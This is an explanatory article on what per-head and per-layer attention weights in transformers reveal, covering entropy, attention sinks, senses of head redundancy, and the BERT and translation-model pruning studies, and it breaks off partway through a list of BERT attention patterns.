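# What attention weights per head and per layer show about redundancy, specialisation and function in transformers

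## What an attention head computes

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually text, by letting each position draw information from other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it became the dominant way to build language models. Attention heads move the information between positions. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and for each text, every head produces a table of weights that shows how much each position drew from each other position.

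Anyone who can run a model can record these tables. Since 2019, researchers have used them to describe what heads do and to label some of them specialised, redundant or inactive. Whether the weights justify these labels depends on what else a head computes, because computing the weights is only half of the computation.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a transformer processes text, a separate program cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. BERT, a Google model that many studies of heads examine, uses a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Every input to BERT also starts with a special classification token and has a separator token between sentences. A head can attend to these special tokens as it can to any other, even though they don't stand for words.

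The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smaller version of BERT) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The smaller BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads, and the larger has 24 layers of 16, or 384. Each layer has an attention block, which contains the heads, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, so only the heads move information between positions.

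Both blocks add their results to the vector they receive instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at a position the residual stream. It is the token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. The stream does no processing of its own. Layers read from it through one linear map and add their results back through another. What one layer adds stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

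### Queries, keys and values

At every position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), an introductory monograph, explains them in words: the query represents what information a position seeks, the key what information a position offers, and the value holds the information itself. If we stack the queries of all tokens as the rows of a matrix Q, and do the same with the keys and values to get K and V, the attention weights are

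$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The product of Q and the transpose of K gives one score for every pair of positions, and the score is high where the query and key point the same way. The head then divides every score by the square root of d_k, the number of entries in a key. Vaswani and colleagues added this step because dot products tend to grow in magnitude as d_k increases. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. Large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients are very small, which slows training. Their keys had 64 entries, so they divided by 8.

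The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of its row. Each weight is therefore between 0 and 1, and the weights for each reading position sum to 1. The resulting matrix A is the attention map. Its entry in row i, column j is the share of position i's attention that goes to position j.

Next the head multiplies the map by the values. Row i of the product AV, the head output, is an average of the value vectors, weighted by the attention from position i. Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If their value vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the head output is about (0.24, 0.09). The first position contributes nothing because its value vector is zero, yet someone who saw only the weights would pick it as the most important.

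One step remains, the output projection. Vaswani and colleagues lay the outputs of all heads in a layer side by side and multiply the long vector by one more learned matrix, which brings the result back to the width of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can cut this matrix into blocks, one per head, and get the same result by projecting each head separately and adding up. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, head h adds to position i the vector

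$$\sum_{j} A^{h}_{ij}\; x_j\, W^{h}_V W^{h}_O$$

where x_j is the residual stream at position j, W_V the matrix that makes values and W_O the head's own block of the output projection. This sum is what makes it reasonable to talk about single heads in the first place. Within a layer no head depends on the results of its neighbours, and their contributions simply add.

Studies differ on whether a head's output includes the projection. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the output before the projection, while Elhage and colleagues include it. A head's output could be large by one measure and small by the other, so readers comparing output sizes across studies need to know which measure each study used.

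### Where a head reads and what it writes

The formula for A uses only queries and keys, and W_V and W_O are applied afterwards. The attention weights therefore determine where a head reads, while the values and the projection determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues call these two parts the QK (query-key) circuit and the OV (output-value) circuit, and describe the choice of source tokens as "completely separable" from what the head moves. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, assigns reading to the QK matrix and writing to the OV matrix. This summary is useful but slightly imprecise, because the value matrix also selects what the head takes from the position it attends to.

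An example from Elhage and colleagues, who studied very small attention-only transformers, illustrates this division. In a one-layer model, each head acts on triples of tokens: an earlier source token, the present token, and a next token that the head makes more likely. A head can learn to attend from "in" back to "keep" and raise the probability of "mind", and to attend from "at" back to "keep" and raise the probability of "bay". But its output depends only on the source token, "keep", and the weight that token gets, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The head's attention map shows that "in" and "at" both attend to "keep", but it doesn't show the effect on "mind" and "bay" or the resulting error.

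Elhage and colleagues also report hints that some heads clear space in the residual stream. These heads attend mainly to the current token and write roughly the negative of what they read there, which would delete it. Such a head would look the same on an attention map as one that attends to the current token and reinforces what it reads.

The separation holds within one head but becomes less clear across layers. Heads in layer 1 write to the residual stream, and heads in layer 2 compute their queries and keys from it, so a later layer's attention map partly reflects what earlier heads wrote. The vector at each position also accumulates information about other tokens. Ten layers up, a weight of 0.5 on the position of the word "cat" applies to the whole vector there, and information about "cat" may be a small part of it.

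The weights are still useful. They are exact, and a head copies nothing from a position whose weight is zero. In *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention mechanisms, Singh (2026) credits standard transformers with weights that can be inspected directly, but warns against treating them as a causal explanation of what the model does.

### Models that read both ways and models that look back

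The original translation model had an encoder, which took in the source sentence, and a decoder, which wrote the translation one token at a time. Most later models keep only one of the two, and which one they keep changes what an attention map can look like.

BERT is an encoder, in which every token can attend to every other. Devlin and colleagues trained it by choosing 15% of the tokens, hiding most of these, and having the model predict the originals from the context on both sides. GPT and its successors are decoders, which learn to predict the next token. If a decoder could attend to later positions during training, it could simply copy the next token, so a mask sets the scores of those positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their attention weights exactly zero. Devlin and colleagues made the smaller BERT the same size as OpenAI's first GPT to allow comparison, and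 describe the two as nearly identical in architecture apart from this mask.

The mask affects comparisons of attention statistics. In a decoder, the first token can attend only to itself, the second can attend to two positions, and every token can attend to the first. If a head spreads its weight evenly over a text of 100 tokens, the first token receives 1% on average in an encoder but about 5% in a decoder, because the early rows divide their weight among fewer positions. A raw average that shows a decoder head favouring the start of the text may therefore reflect only the mask.

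Much of the early work on heads used BERT, an encoder, but interest has since moved to decoders, which can write text. Encoders are still widely used for classification and search. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, counted 90 million downloads of the smaller BERT in March 2025. They also trained five encoder-decoder pairs, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair had the same data and shape but differed in the direction of attention and the training objective. The encoders did better at classification and retrieval and the decoders at generating text, and these differences remained after 50 billion tokens of further training with the opposite objective. Findings about BERT's heads may therefore not apply to a decoder, even one of the same size and age.

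A decoder that generates one token at a time needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens at each step, so it stores them in a key-value cache. To shrink this cache, many designs let several heads share one set of keys and values. Each head still has its own queries, and so its own attention map. The outputs of heads that share values can therefore differ only through where each head attends and how its block of the output projection transforms the result.

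### Three meanings of "redundant"

Studies of heads often use three operations. Ablation means switching a component off, or replacing its output with something else, to see what changes. Pruning means removing components permanently, with or without further training to recover lost performance. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on examples of a particular task, as Devlin and colleagues did with BERT, updating all its parameters.

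Researchers usually test whether a head is redundant by ablating or pruning it, but "redundant" has at least three meanings in this literature.

Redundancy can mean that heads are similar. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) compared the attention distributions of every pair of heads in BERT using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. Heads in the same layer often had similar distributions, which the paper calls an "apparent redundancy".

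Redundancy can mean that a head is removable. Voita and colleagues (2019) removed many heads from a translation model with little loss in performance. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) calls a head "redundant given the rest of the model" if the model performs comparably without it.

It can also mean that a head is inactive, adding almost nothing to the residual stream on a given input. Whether a head is inactive in this sense depends on the input, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues choose which heads to switch off separately for each input, whereas ordinary pruning removes the same heads every time.

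A head can be redundant in one of these senses and not in the others. Two heads with identical attention maps may carry different values and so produce different outputs, and the model may need both. A head that is active on every input may still be removable, because another head makes up for its loss or because the test does not depend on what the head does. If two heads do the same job, either can be removed alone, but removing both may break the model. A head that is inactive on one kind of text may be needed on another.

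Studies nonetheless switch between senses of "redundant", often within a paragraph. The conclusion of *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) gives two findings together as a reason to prune: the same attention patterns recur across heads, and disabling some attention can improve results. *Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers* (2021) uses the word both for heads that others had pruned and for attention scores that are similar across layers. *VTrans* (2024), a paper on compressing models, applies it to heads that attend to the classification token, to the reading token itself or broadly to everything, and says they can be pruned. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, treats "redundant" and "could be pruned with little impact" as a single finding.

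Inactive heads are also sometimes assumed to be removable. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) studies heads that put most of their weight on the first token. Since the weights must sum to 1, a head with nothing relevant to read must still put them somewhere, and the first token is a harmless place. The paper calls such heads "functionally redundant". It has better grounds than most, since its definition also requires that ablating the head makes almost no difference. But it tests this mainly by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and a head could matter for tasks that such an exam leaves out.

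Some papers distinguish between senses of "redundant". *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, defines a causally redundant head as one whose replacement barely changes the combined output of its layer, and an information-redundant head as one whose information content barely changes when image or text tokens come in. Both definitions are closest to the sense "inactive", yet finding these heads still required two filters.

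### Why researchers study heads

Researchers study attention weights partly to understand the models. Vaswani and colleagues suggested in 2017 that attention might make models easier to interpret, and from plotted examples they thought that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks". Models have grown since then. One with 70 billion parameters has thousands of heads across dozens of layers, as Singh notes, and nobody can inspect them all by eye.

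The other motive is to reduce computation. Every head compares every token with every other, so a text twice as long takes four times as many comparisons. At 128,000 tokens, a length that several commercial systems accept, these comparisons can account for most of the computation needed to run the model. Some of it could be saved if some heads contribute nothing, or if several compute nearly the same map.

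The two motives call for different evidence. An engineer who wants a model that is cheaper to run only needs to know that, without a given head, it still performs well on the tasks people will give it. Someone who wants to understand the model needs to know what the head was doing, and removing it without hurting performance reveals little about that.

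## Turning attention weights into numbers per head and per layer

Raw attention maps are too large to use directly. The smaller BERT produces 144 maps for every text. For a text of 128 tokens, each map holds 16,384 weights, so the 144 maps hold about 2.4 million. To compare heads, researchers reduce each map to a single number, such as how widely the head spreads its weight or how far back it attends.

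Researchers choose a set of texts, usually of fixed length, run the model once on each, and store one attention map per head. They then compute a statistic for each row of the map, which corresponds to one reading position, and average it over the positions in each text and over all texts. This gives one number per head, which they can lay out as a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each head. Many studies also average over the heads in a layer to get one number per layer.

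Some studies use attention weights from only a few positions. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) tests texts of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens but uses only the positions from which the model predicts the first three tokens of the answer. The model has to find the relevant passage at those positions, and an average over the whole text would mostly reflect other positions.

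### Entropy

The most common statistic is entropy, which measures how widely a position spreads its weight. For reading position i it is

$$H_i = -\sum_{j} A_{ij} \ln A_{ij}$$

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. It is 0 when one token gets all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln N, when all N tokens get equal weight. Raising e to the entropy gives an effective number of tokens, which is easier to picture.

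Suppose a position gives four tokens the weights 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The four terms of the entropy sum are about 0.095, 0.150, 0.105 and 0.078, so the entropy is 0.43 nats, the same as attention spread equally over about 1.5 tokens. Equal weights of 0.25 would give 1.39 nats, or four tokens. The three small weights make up a tenth of the attention but more than three quarters of the entropy, so entropy is quite sensitive to how a head distributes the weight outside its top token.

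Entropy does not depend on which tokens get the weight. If the 0.90 moves from a relevant word to a comma, the entropy stays at 0.43. *Head Dimension Matters* warns that low entropy doesn't establish that the attended positions are relevant. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) notes that low entropy doesn't imply better performance either, and uses its entropy profiles only as a source of hypotheses.

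Entropy also doesn't show whether the model needs the head. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*. When the task was to compute the product of two numbers plus a third, two heads in the first layer had the same entropy, 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ablating one of them had roughly five times the effect of ablating any other head in any layer, while ablating the other had almost no effect.

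### Maximum weight, distance and share on the first token

Three other statistics are common. To see how they differ, suppose the reading position in the example is the fourth token of a text in a decoder, so it can attend to itself and the three earlier tokens. The 0.90 may fall on the first token, with the smaller weights following in order, or the order may be reversed, with the 0.90 on the reading token.

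| Statistic | 0.90 on the first token | 0.90 on the reading token | Even weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1.39 |
| Maximum weight | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Distance (tokens) | 2.83 | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| Share on the first token | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The average maximum weight is the largest weight in each row, averaged over rows and texts. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, call it the "confidence" of a head and exclude the end-of-sentence symbol when computing it. In their translation models, it exceeded 0.8 for every head that consistently attended to a neighbouring token. It also agreed reasonably well with a separate estimate of each head's importance. The one exception was the head that this estimate ranked highest in the first layer, which tends to attend to the rarest words of a sentence. Its maximum weight was low,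 so selecting heads by confidence alone would have missed it.

Maximum weight is easier to read than entropy, but it doesn't show how the remaining weight is distributed. A position that gives 0.50 to one token and 0.50 to another has the same maximum weight as one that gives 0.50 to one token and 0.01 to each of fifty others. Their entropies are equivalent to attention spread evenly over 2 tokens and about 14 tokens, respectively.

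The average distance attended is the number of tokens between the reading position and the attended one, weighted by attention. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, compute it over a whole set of texts X as

$$\bar{D} = \frac{\sum_{x \in X} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}(x)\,(i-j)}{\sum_{x \in X} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}(x)}$$

In the smallest GPT-2, a decoder with 144 heads, attention distance across 10,000 Wikipedia sentences was greatest in the deepest layers. But it varied a lot between heads, even within a layer, with a standard deviation of 3.6 tokens.

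An average distance of 10 may mean that a head attends ten tokens back, or that it divides its weight equally between the current token and one twenty tokens back. Distance also can't separate a head that focuses on something far away from one that spreads its weight over everything. In a sentence of 28 tokens, a decoder head with perfectly even weights has an average distance of about 7. Vig and Belinkov found a correlation of 0.61 between distance and entropy, which is consistent with many long-distance heads being diffuse. But the head with the longest average distance, 14.2 tokens, had an entropy of only 0.41 nats, because it attends to individual words in repeated phrases, which are often far apart. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026), which measures both quantities in image models, notes that a head can also attend locally and still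 spread its weight over many neighbours.

The share on the first token is the average of the first column of the map. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, define it for a text of T tokens as

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{i1}$$

They use it to find attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much weight although heads take little information from them. They count a head as having a sink on the first token if that token's share of the weight exceeds 0.3, a threshold they chose by experiment because, they say, there is no principled way to set it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that the measure misses heads that divide their weight among several sinks. Entropy detects these heads, but neither statistic uses the value vectors.

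### Counting or excluding special tokens

In Vig and Belinkov's data, 57% of all attention went to the first token of the sentence, and for some heads the share was more than 97%. Vig and Belinkov judged this attention uninformative and excluded it. Before computing entropy, they rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1.

Excluding the first token can change the result a lot. In the four-token example with 0.90 on the first token, the remaining weights become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their entropy is 1.03 nats, or 2.8 tokens out of a possible 3. The position's attention looks sharply focused with the first token included and almost evenly spread without it. Because the remaining weights would otherwise have a disproportionate influence, Vig and Belinkov dropped positions that gave the first token more than 90% of their attention, a cutoff that would not exclude this example at exactly 90%.

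Studies differ in how they treat special tokens when computing attention entropy. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), on models of protein sequences, excludes the start and end markers as positions that attend to other tokens but keeps them as tokens that can receive attention. Each choice is reasonable, since including special tokens shows where all the weight goes, while excluding them shows what a head does with the weight it gives to real content. But entropies from studies that made different choices are not comparable, even for the same model.

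### Short and long texts

The maximum possible entropy rises with the number of visible tokens, from 2.77 nats at 16 tokens to 4.85 at 128 and 8.32 at 4,096. Measured entropy tends to rise too. *LM-Infinite* (2023) proves that entropy grows without limit as the text gets longer if the scores before the softmax stay within fixed bounds, and reports a steady rise in practice. Under the same assumption, *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that entropy approaches its maximum. A head that looks narrow on sentences can therefore look broad on documents.

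The usual remedy is to divide entropy by its maximum, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. In a decoder the maximum varies by position, because position i can attend to only i tokens. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) plots the entropy of every head against this changing maximum. Heads in the lower layers stay close to it, but most heads have roughly constant entropy at all positions.

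Dividing entropy by the maximum possible at each position distorts the scores of heads whose entropy is constant. A head that always divides its weight evenly among three tokens has an entropy of 1.10 nats at any text length, but its normalised score falls from 0.48 at position 10 to 0.16 at position 1,000, as if it had become more focused. Raw entropy suits heads that attend to a fixed number of tokens, while normalised entropy suits heads that attend to a fixed proportion of the text. Since a model has both kinds of head, it makes sense to report both measures. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) defines two further variants, one computed from only the k largest weights and one from only the first 256 positions, and uses them to check its results.

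Entropy is also harder to compute reliably for long texts. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) warns that thousands of tiny weights can make the sum unstable at the precision computers use, and that the calculation sometimes returns no valid number.

Counting small weights can also mislead. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures the sparsity of a map as the proportion of its entries below a fixed threshold. If a head spreads its weight evenly over 10,000 tokens, each gets 0.0001, so with any threshold above that the head counts as completely sparse, even though its attention is as diffuse as possible. As written, the formula also includes the entries that a decoder's mask sets to zero, which are almost half the map. The paper's entropy results are therefore better evidence for its argument that long texts make attention sparser. Models trained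 on longer texts had lower attention entropy at every length tested.

The share on the first token, by contrast, tends to fall as texts get longer. This would happen to some extent even if a decoder head spread its weights evenly, since the first token would then receive 21% on average in a text of 16 tokens and 7% in a text of 64. Gu and colleagues therefore fix the length at 64 tokens, which puts their threshold of 0.3 well above the share from even weights. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, averaged the attention maps of Llama-2-7B, a decoder, over 256 sentences of 16 tokens each. The first token dominated in every head above the two lowest layers. Short sentences favour the first token, but they do not fully explain this result, since the first token often still received more than half of the weight at a length of 4,096 tokens.

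### The choice of text

Even at a fixed length, the kind of text affects the result. Gu and colleagues found that 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B exceeded the threshold on natural text and 91% on random tokens. None did when a single token was repeated 64 times, because every position then has the same vector and the first no longer stands out. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) varied the amount of noise in artificial sequences. In a small model with four heads per layer, the weight on the sink was 0.095 when 15% of the positions held random symbols and 0.438 when half did. This is a large change for the same architecture, but it comes from a single calibration run.

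Evidence is mixed on whether attention to the first token varies between kinds of ordinary text. Gu and colleagues saw almost no difference between 17 kinds of text from a standard training collection. But Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found differences between three multiple-choice benchmarks on one model, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. They adjusted the threshold for first-token share until it flagged 15% of heads, which took a threshold of 0.077 on MMLU, 0.109 on WinoGrande and 0.265 on PIQA. The flagged heads were mostly in later layers on MMLU, but on PIQA they included large fractions of the early layers. Prompt length may explain some of this, since the MMLU and WinoGrande prompts included five worked examples and the PIQA prompts had none. Either way, a threshold taken from one dataset can flag quite different heads on another.

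### Averages that hide differences

The order of averaging matters because the entropy of an average is at least as high as the average of the entropies. If one head has weights of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 and another has the same weights in reverse, each has an entropy of 0.43 nats. Averaging their maps first gives weights of 0.46, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.46, with an entropy of 0.97 nats, equivalent to even attention over about 2.6 tokens, so the layer looks moderately diffuse although both heads are narrow.

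Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem across samples by computing each sample's entropy before averaging. But averaging a layer's heads first is common. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* does it, and so does *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026), which selects layers by their entropy. This may work well enough for choosing a layer, but it gives little information about any individual head in it.

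Averaging in the right order still loses information. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) finds that heads in LLaMA-1B differ more in layers with high average entropy than in layers with low average entropy. A high layer average may therefore come from a mixture of broad and narrow heads. An average for a single head can also hide variation across positions. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plots entropy against reading position and finds that some heads have entropy below 0.00001 throughout, while the entropy of others changes from one position to the next.

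Sandoval-Segura and colleagues divided each head's score by the mean for its layer, to compare it only with other heads in that layer. When they set thresholds to flag about 10% of heads with each version of the first-token share, only 61% of the heads flagged by the normalised version were also flagged by the original.

### What the 2019 study of BERT found

*What Does BERT Look At?*, by Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, is an early and influential analysis of this kind. They ran the smaller BERT model on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments, each made of two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens long, and extracted all 144 attention maps for each segment.

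They first measured attention by relative position. Most heads gave little weight to the current token. On average, four heads (in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8) gave more than half of their weight to the previous token, and five heads (in layers 1, 2, 3 and 6) gave more than half to the next token.

They also computed the average entropy of each head. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, spread their attention very broadly, typically giving no single word more than 10% of their weight, which implies an entropy of at least 2.3 nats. Such a head outputs roughly a plain average of the value vectors in the text. Measuring attention from the classification token alone made little difference in most layers, but in the last layer its entropy was 3.89 nats, equivalent to uniform attention over about 49 tokens. Clark and colleagues connect this to BERT's training, which uses the token's final vector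 to predict whether the second paragraph really follows the first, so it makes sense for the token to gather information from the whole input.

Much of the attention went to tokens with little meaning. Early heads often attended to the classification token, middle heads to the separators, and deep heads to full stops and commas. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separator tokens, whereas a token that occurs twice in 128 positions would get about 1.6% if weights were even.

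Clark and colleagues suggest that attending to a separator is a way of doing nothing when a head's usual function does not apply. In one head of layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. If separators instead collected a summary of the segment for other heads to read, heads should attend broadly from the separator positions, but they gave more than 90% of their weight there to the separators themselves. Clark and colleagues also computed how strongly BERT's training loss responds to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 upwards, where attention to separators becomes high, small changes in that attention had very little effect on the loss. This supports their suggestion, though the result covers only small changes to the weights.

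To link attention to grammar, Clark and colleagues treated each head as a simple classifier. For every word, the head's prediction was whichever other word got the most weight. BERT splits about 8% of words into pieces, so they added up the weights going to a word's pieces and averaged the weights coming from them. They compared the predictions with grammatical annotations of *Wall Street Journal* articles. As a baseline they used the best fixed rule, such as "always choose the next word".

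| Relation | Best head (layer-head) | Accuracy of head (%) | Best fixed rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and its particle | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Noun and its determiner | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Verb and its direct object | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Verb and its passive auxiliary | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Preposition and its object | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun and a noun that modifies it | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
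| Verb and its subject | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

These figures are informative because they can be compared with a fixed-rule baseline. Always choosing the next word matches the 70% accuracy for nouns that modify nouns. Position explains much less of the accuracy for direct objects and determiners. No head did well on grammar as a whole, and Clark and colleagues say that for many relations BERT's heads only slightly improve on the baseline.

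They also tested coreference, the task of finding an earlier mention of the same person or thing. One head in layer 5 chose a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest mention was correct 27% of the time, matching the main word was correct 52% of the time, and a system of hand-written rules was correct 69% of the time.

To measure how much grammatical information BERT's attention heads contain together, researchers trained a small classifier to predict which word each word depends on from the attention weights of all heads. It was right for 61% of words, and for 77% when it also received pretrained word vectors. The version with word vectors reached only 30% when most of BERT's parameters were random, so the result depends on what BERT had learned. But word vectors combined with the distance between words reached 58% without any attention weights, so simpler information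 is enough to reach much of the 77%.

Clark and colleagues plotted their comparison of every pair of heads, placing similar heads close together. The heads formed several clusters, which often matched behaviours they had already found, such as attending to separators. They were surprised that heads in the same layer were similar, because other researchers had improved translation models by encouraging heads to differ. They suggest that the cause may be BERT's training, which randomly sets some attention weights to zero and so may favour heads that can stand in for one another.

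## Naming what a head attends to

Entropy and distance describe the shape of a head's attention, but not what it attends to. To identify that, researchers give heads labels such as "previous token" or "subject of the verb". They need a rule for when a head qualifies for a label, because one head will always be the best at any task, even if it performs badly.

The rule matters even for the simplest label. Voita and colleagues call a head positional if its largest weight falls on the same relative position, such as the previous token, at least 90% of the time. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, instead average the weight that each token gives to the one before it. For a text of T tokens, this score is

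$$S_{\text{prev}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} A_{i,\,i-1}$$

Suppose one head always gives 0.40 of its attention to the previous token and spreads the rest thinly over many tokens. The previous token always has the largest weight, so the head meets the 90% rule, although its average score is only 0.40. Another head gives the previous token 0.95 at 60% of positions and attends to a separator at the others. Its average score is higher, at 0.57, but it fails the 90% rule.

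### Positions, grammar and rare words in translation models

Voita and colleagues trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French, and labelled the heads of the encoder, which has 6 layers of 8 heads. They first estimated each head's importance using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the score of the predicted word back through the network, dividing it at each step according to how much each neuron contributed. A head's relevance is the sum of its neurons' scores divided by the total for its layer. In each layer, a few heads were far more relevant than the others.

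They then inspected attention maps, mainly those of the most relevant heads, and saw three functions: attending to a neighbouring token, to a grammatically related word, and to rare words. Because they looked mostly at highly ranked heads, they could easily have missed functions that only low-ranked heads have. This selection also partly explains their finding that important heads have interpretable functions.

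Positional heads all attended to either the previous or the next token, and they were largely the same heads that ranked as most relevant.

Voita and colleagues ran a parser on a large number of held-out sentences and checked four grammatical relations. As in *What Does BERT Look At?*, they compared each head's accuracy with that of a fixed rule. A head's accuracy was how often its largest weight, excluding the end-of-sentence symbol, went from one word of a related pair to the other. The rule always chose the most common relative position for the relation. They called a head syntactic if its accuracy was at least 10% higher than the rule's.

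The table gives the best head for each relation in two English–Russian models. One was trained on WMT, a standard collection of translated text, and the other on film subtitles. All figures are percentages.

| Attention from and to | Best head, WMT | Baseline, WMT | Best head, subtitles | Baseline, subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb to subject | 45 | 35 | 77 | 45 |
| Subject to verb | 52 | 35 | 70 | 45 |
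| Verb to object | 78 | 41 | 61 | 46 |
| Object to verb | 73 | 41 | 84 | 46 |
| Noun to adjective | 74 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| Adjective to noun | 82 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| Verb to adverb | 48 | 46 | 38 | 33 |
| Adverb to verb | 52 | 46 | 42 | 33 |

The case is strong for objects but weak for adjectives, even though the adjective accuracies are among the highest in the table. An English adjective usually comes right before its noun, so the subtitles model's accuracy of 81% is only one point higher than that of a fixed rule.

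The threshold is also ambiguous, because "10% higher" could mean ten percentage points or a tenth of the baseline. In the WMT model, the best head from adverb to verb scores 6 points, or 13%, above its baseline of 46, so it counts as syntactic only on the second reading.

The best verb-to-subject head was right 45% of the time in the WMT model and 77% in the subtitles model. Voita and colleagues suggest that grammatical person explains the gap, but leave the question open. About 53% of subjects in the subtitles are in the first or second person, compared with 9% in WMT, so getting the Russian verb right depends more on the subject. But the subtitles also have shorter sentences, averaging 8 tokens against 24, which leaves fewer wrong words to choose from, and the subtitles model had more training data.

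The rare-word head appears in the first layer of every model Voita and colleagues trained. They tested it on subtitle sentences whose rarest token was not among the 500 most frequent. Its largest weight fell on the rarest token in 66% of these sentences, and on one of the two rarest in 83%. In the WMT models, it fell on one of the two rarest more than half the time. They give no baseline, but a random pick from 8 tokens would be the rarest one about 13% of the time.

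### Pruning heads with trainable gates

Most heads had no label. They might do nothing useful, or they might do something important that is hard to describe. To find out, Voita and colleagues multiplied the output of each head by a gate before the output projection:

$$\mathrm{MultiHead} = \mathrm{Concat}_i(g_i \cdot \mathrm{head}_i)\,W^O$$

Each head has its own gate, whose value is the same for every sentence. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it.

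Ideally, training would penalise the number of open gates directly. But this number only changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient for training to follow. Voita and colleagues got around this by drawing each gate at random during training from a Hard Concrete distribution. This distribution covers the range from 0 to 1 but gives a real chance to exactly 0 and exactly 1. Its parameters, φ, set how likely the gate is to be closed, and training can adjust them smoothly. The penalty is the expected number of gates that are not closed, and training minimises it together with the ordinary translation loss:

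$$L = L_{\text{xent}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \bigl(1 - P(g_i = 0 \mid \phi_i)\bigr)$$

A larger λ removes more heads. Voita and colleagues started from a fully trained model and continued training with the gates in place. They froze the decoder so that it couldn't compensate for the encoder heads they removed. Nearly every gate ended up either fully open or fully closed, so the result was an ordinary transformer with fewer heads.

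On WMT, 10 of the 48 encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model, which scored about 29.6. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. On subtitles, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU.

Pruning removed the labelled heads last. When the subtitles model had 17 encoder heads left, they still covered every function that Voita and colleagues had identified. This is good evidence that the functions are useful for translation, but weaker evidence about particular heads, because the encoder kept training during pruning. Some functions moved from removed heads to remaining ones, and positional heads began to track grammar as well. A head that was positional in the full model may therefore have survived because of something it learned after pruning began.

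Voita and colleagues also put gates on the decoder's heads, bringing the total to 144 gated heads. On WMT, the model with 75 heads left scored 29.62, no worse than the full model, and the one with 26 left scored 28.90. Models trained from scratch with the same numbers of heads in each layer scored lower, at 29.47 and 28.41, so a model may need more heads to learn a task than to perform it once trained.

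### Classes of attention pattern in BERT

Another way to label heads is by the look of their maps. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, by Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, sorts the maps of the smaller BERT into five classes:

- vertical, where all positions attend to the same few tokens, nearly always the classification token or the separators
- diagonal, where each position attends to the previous or next token
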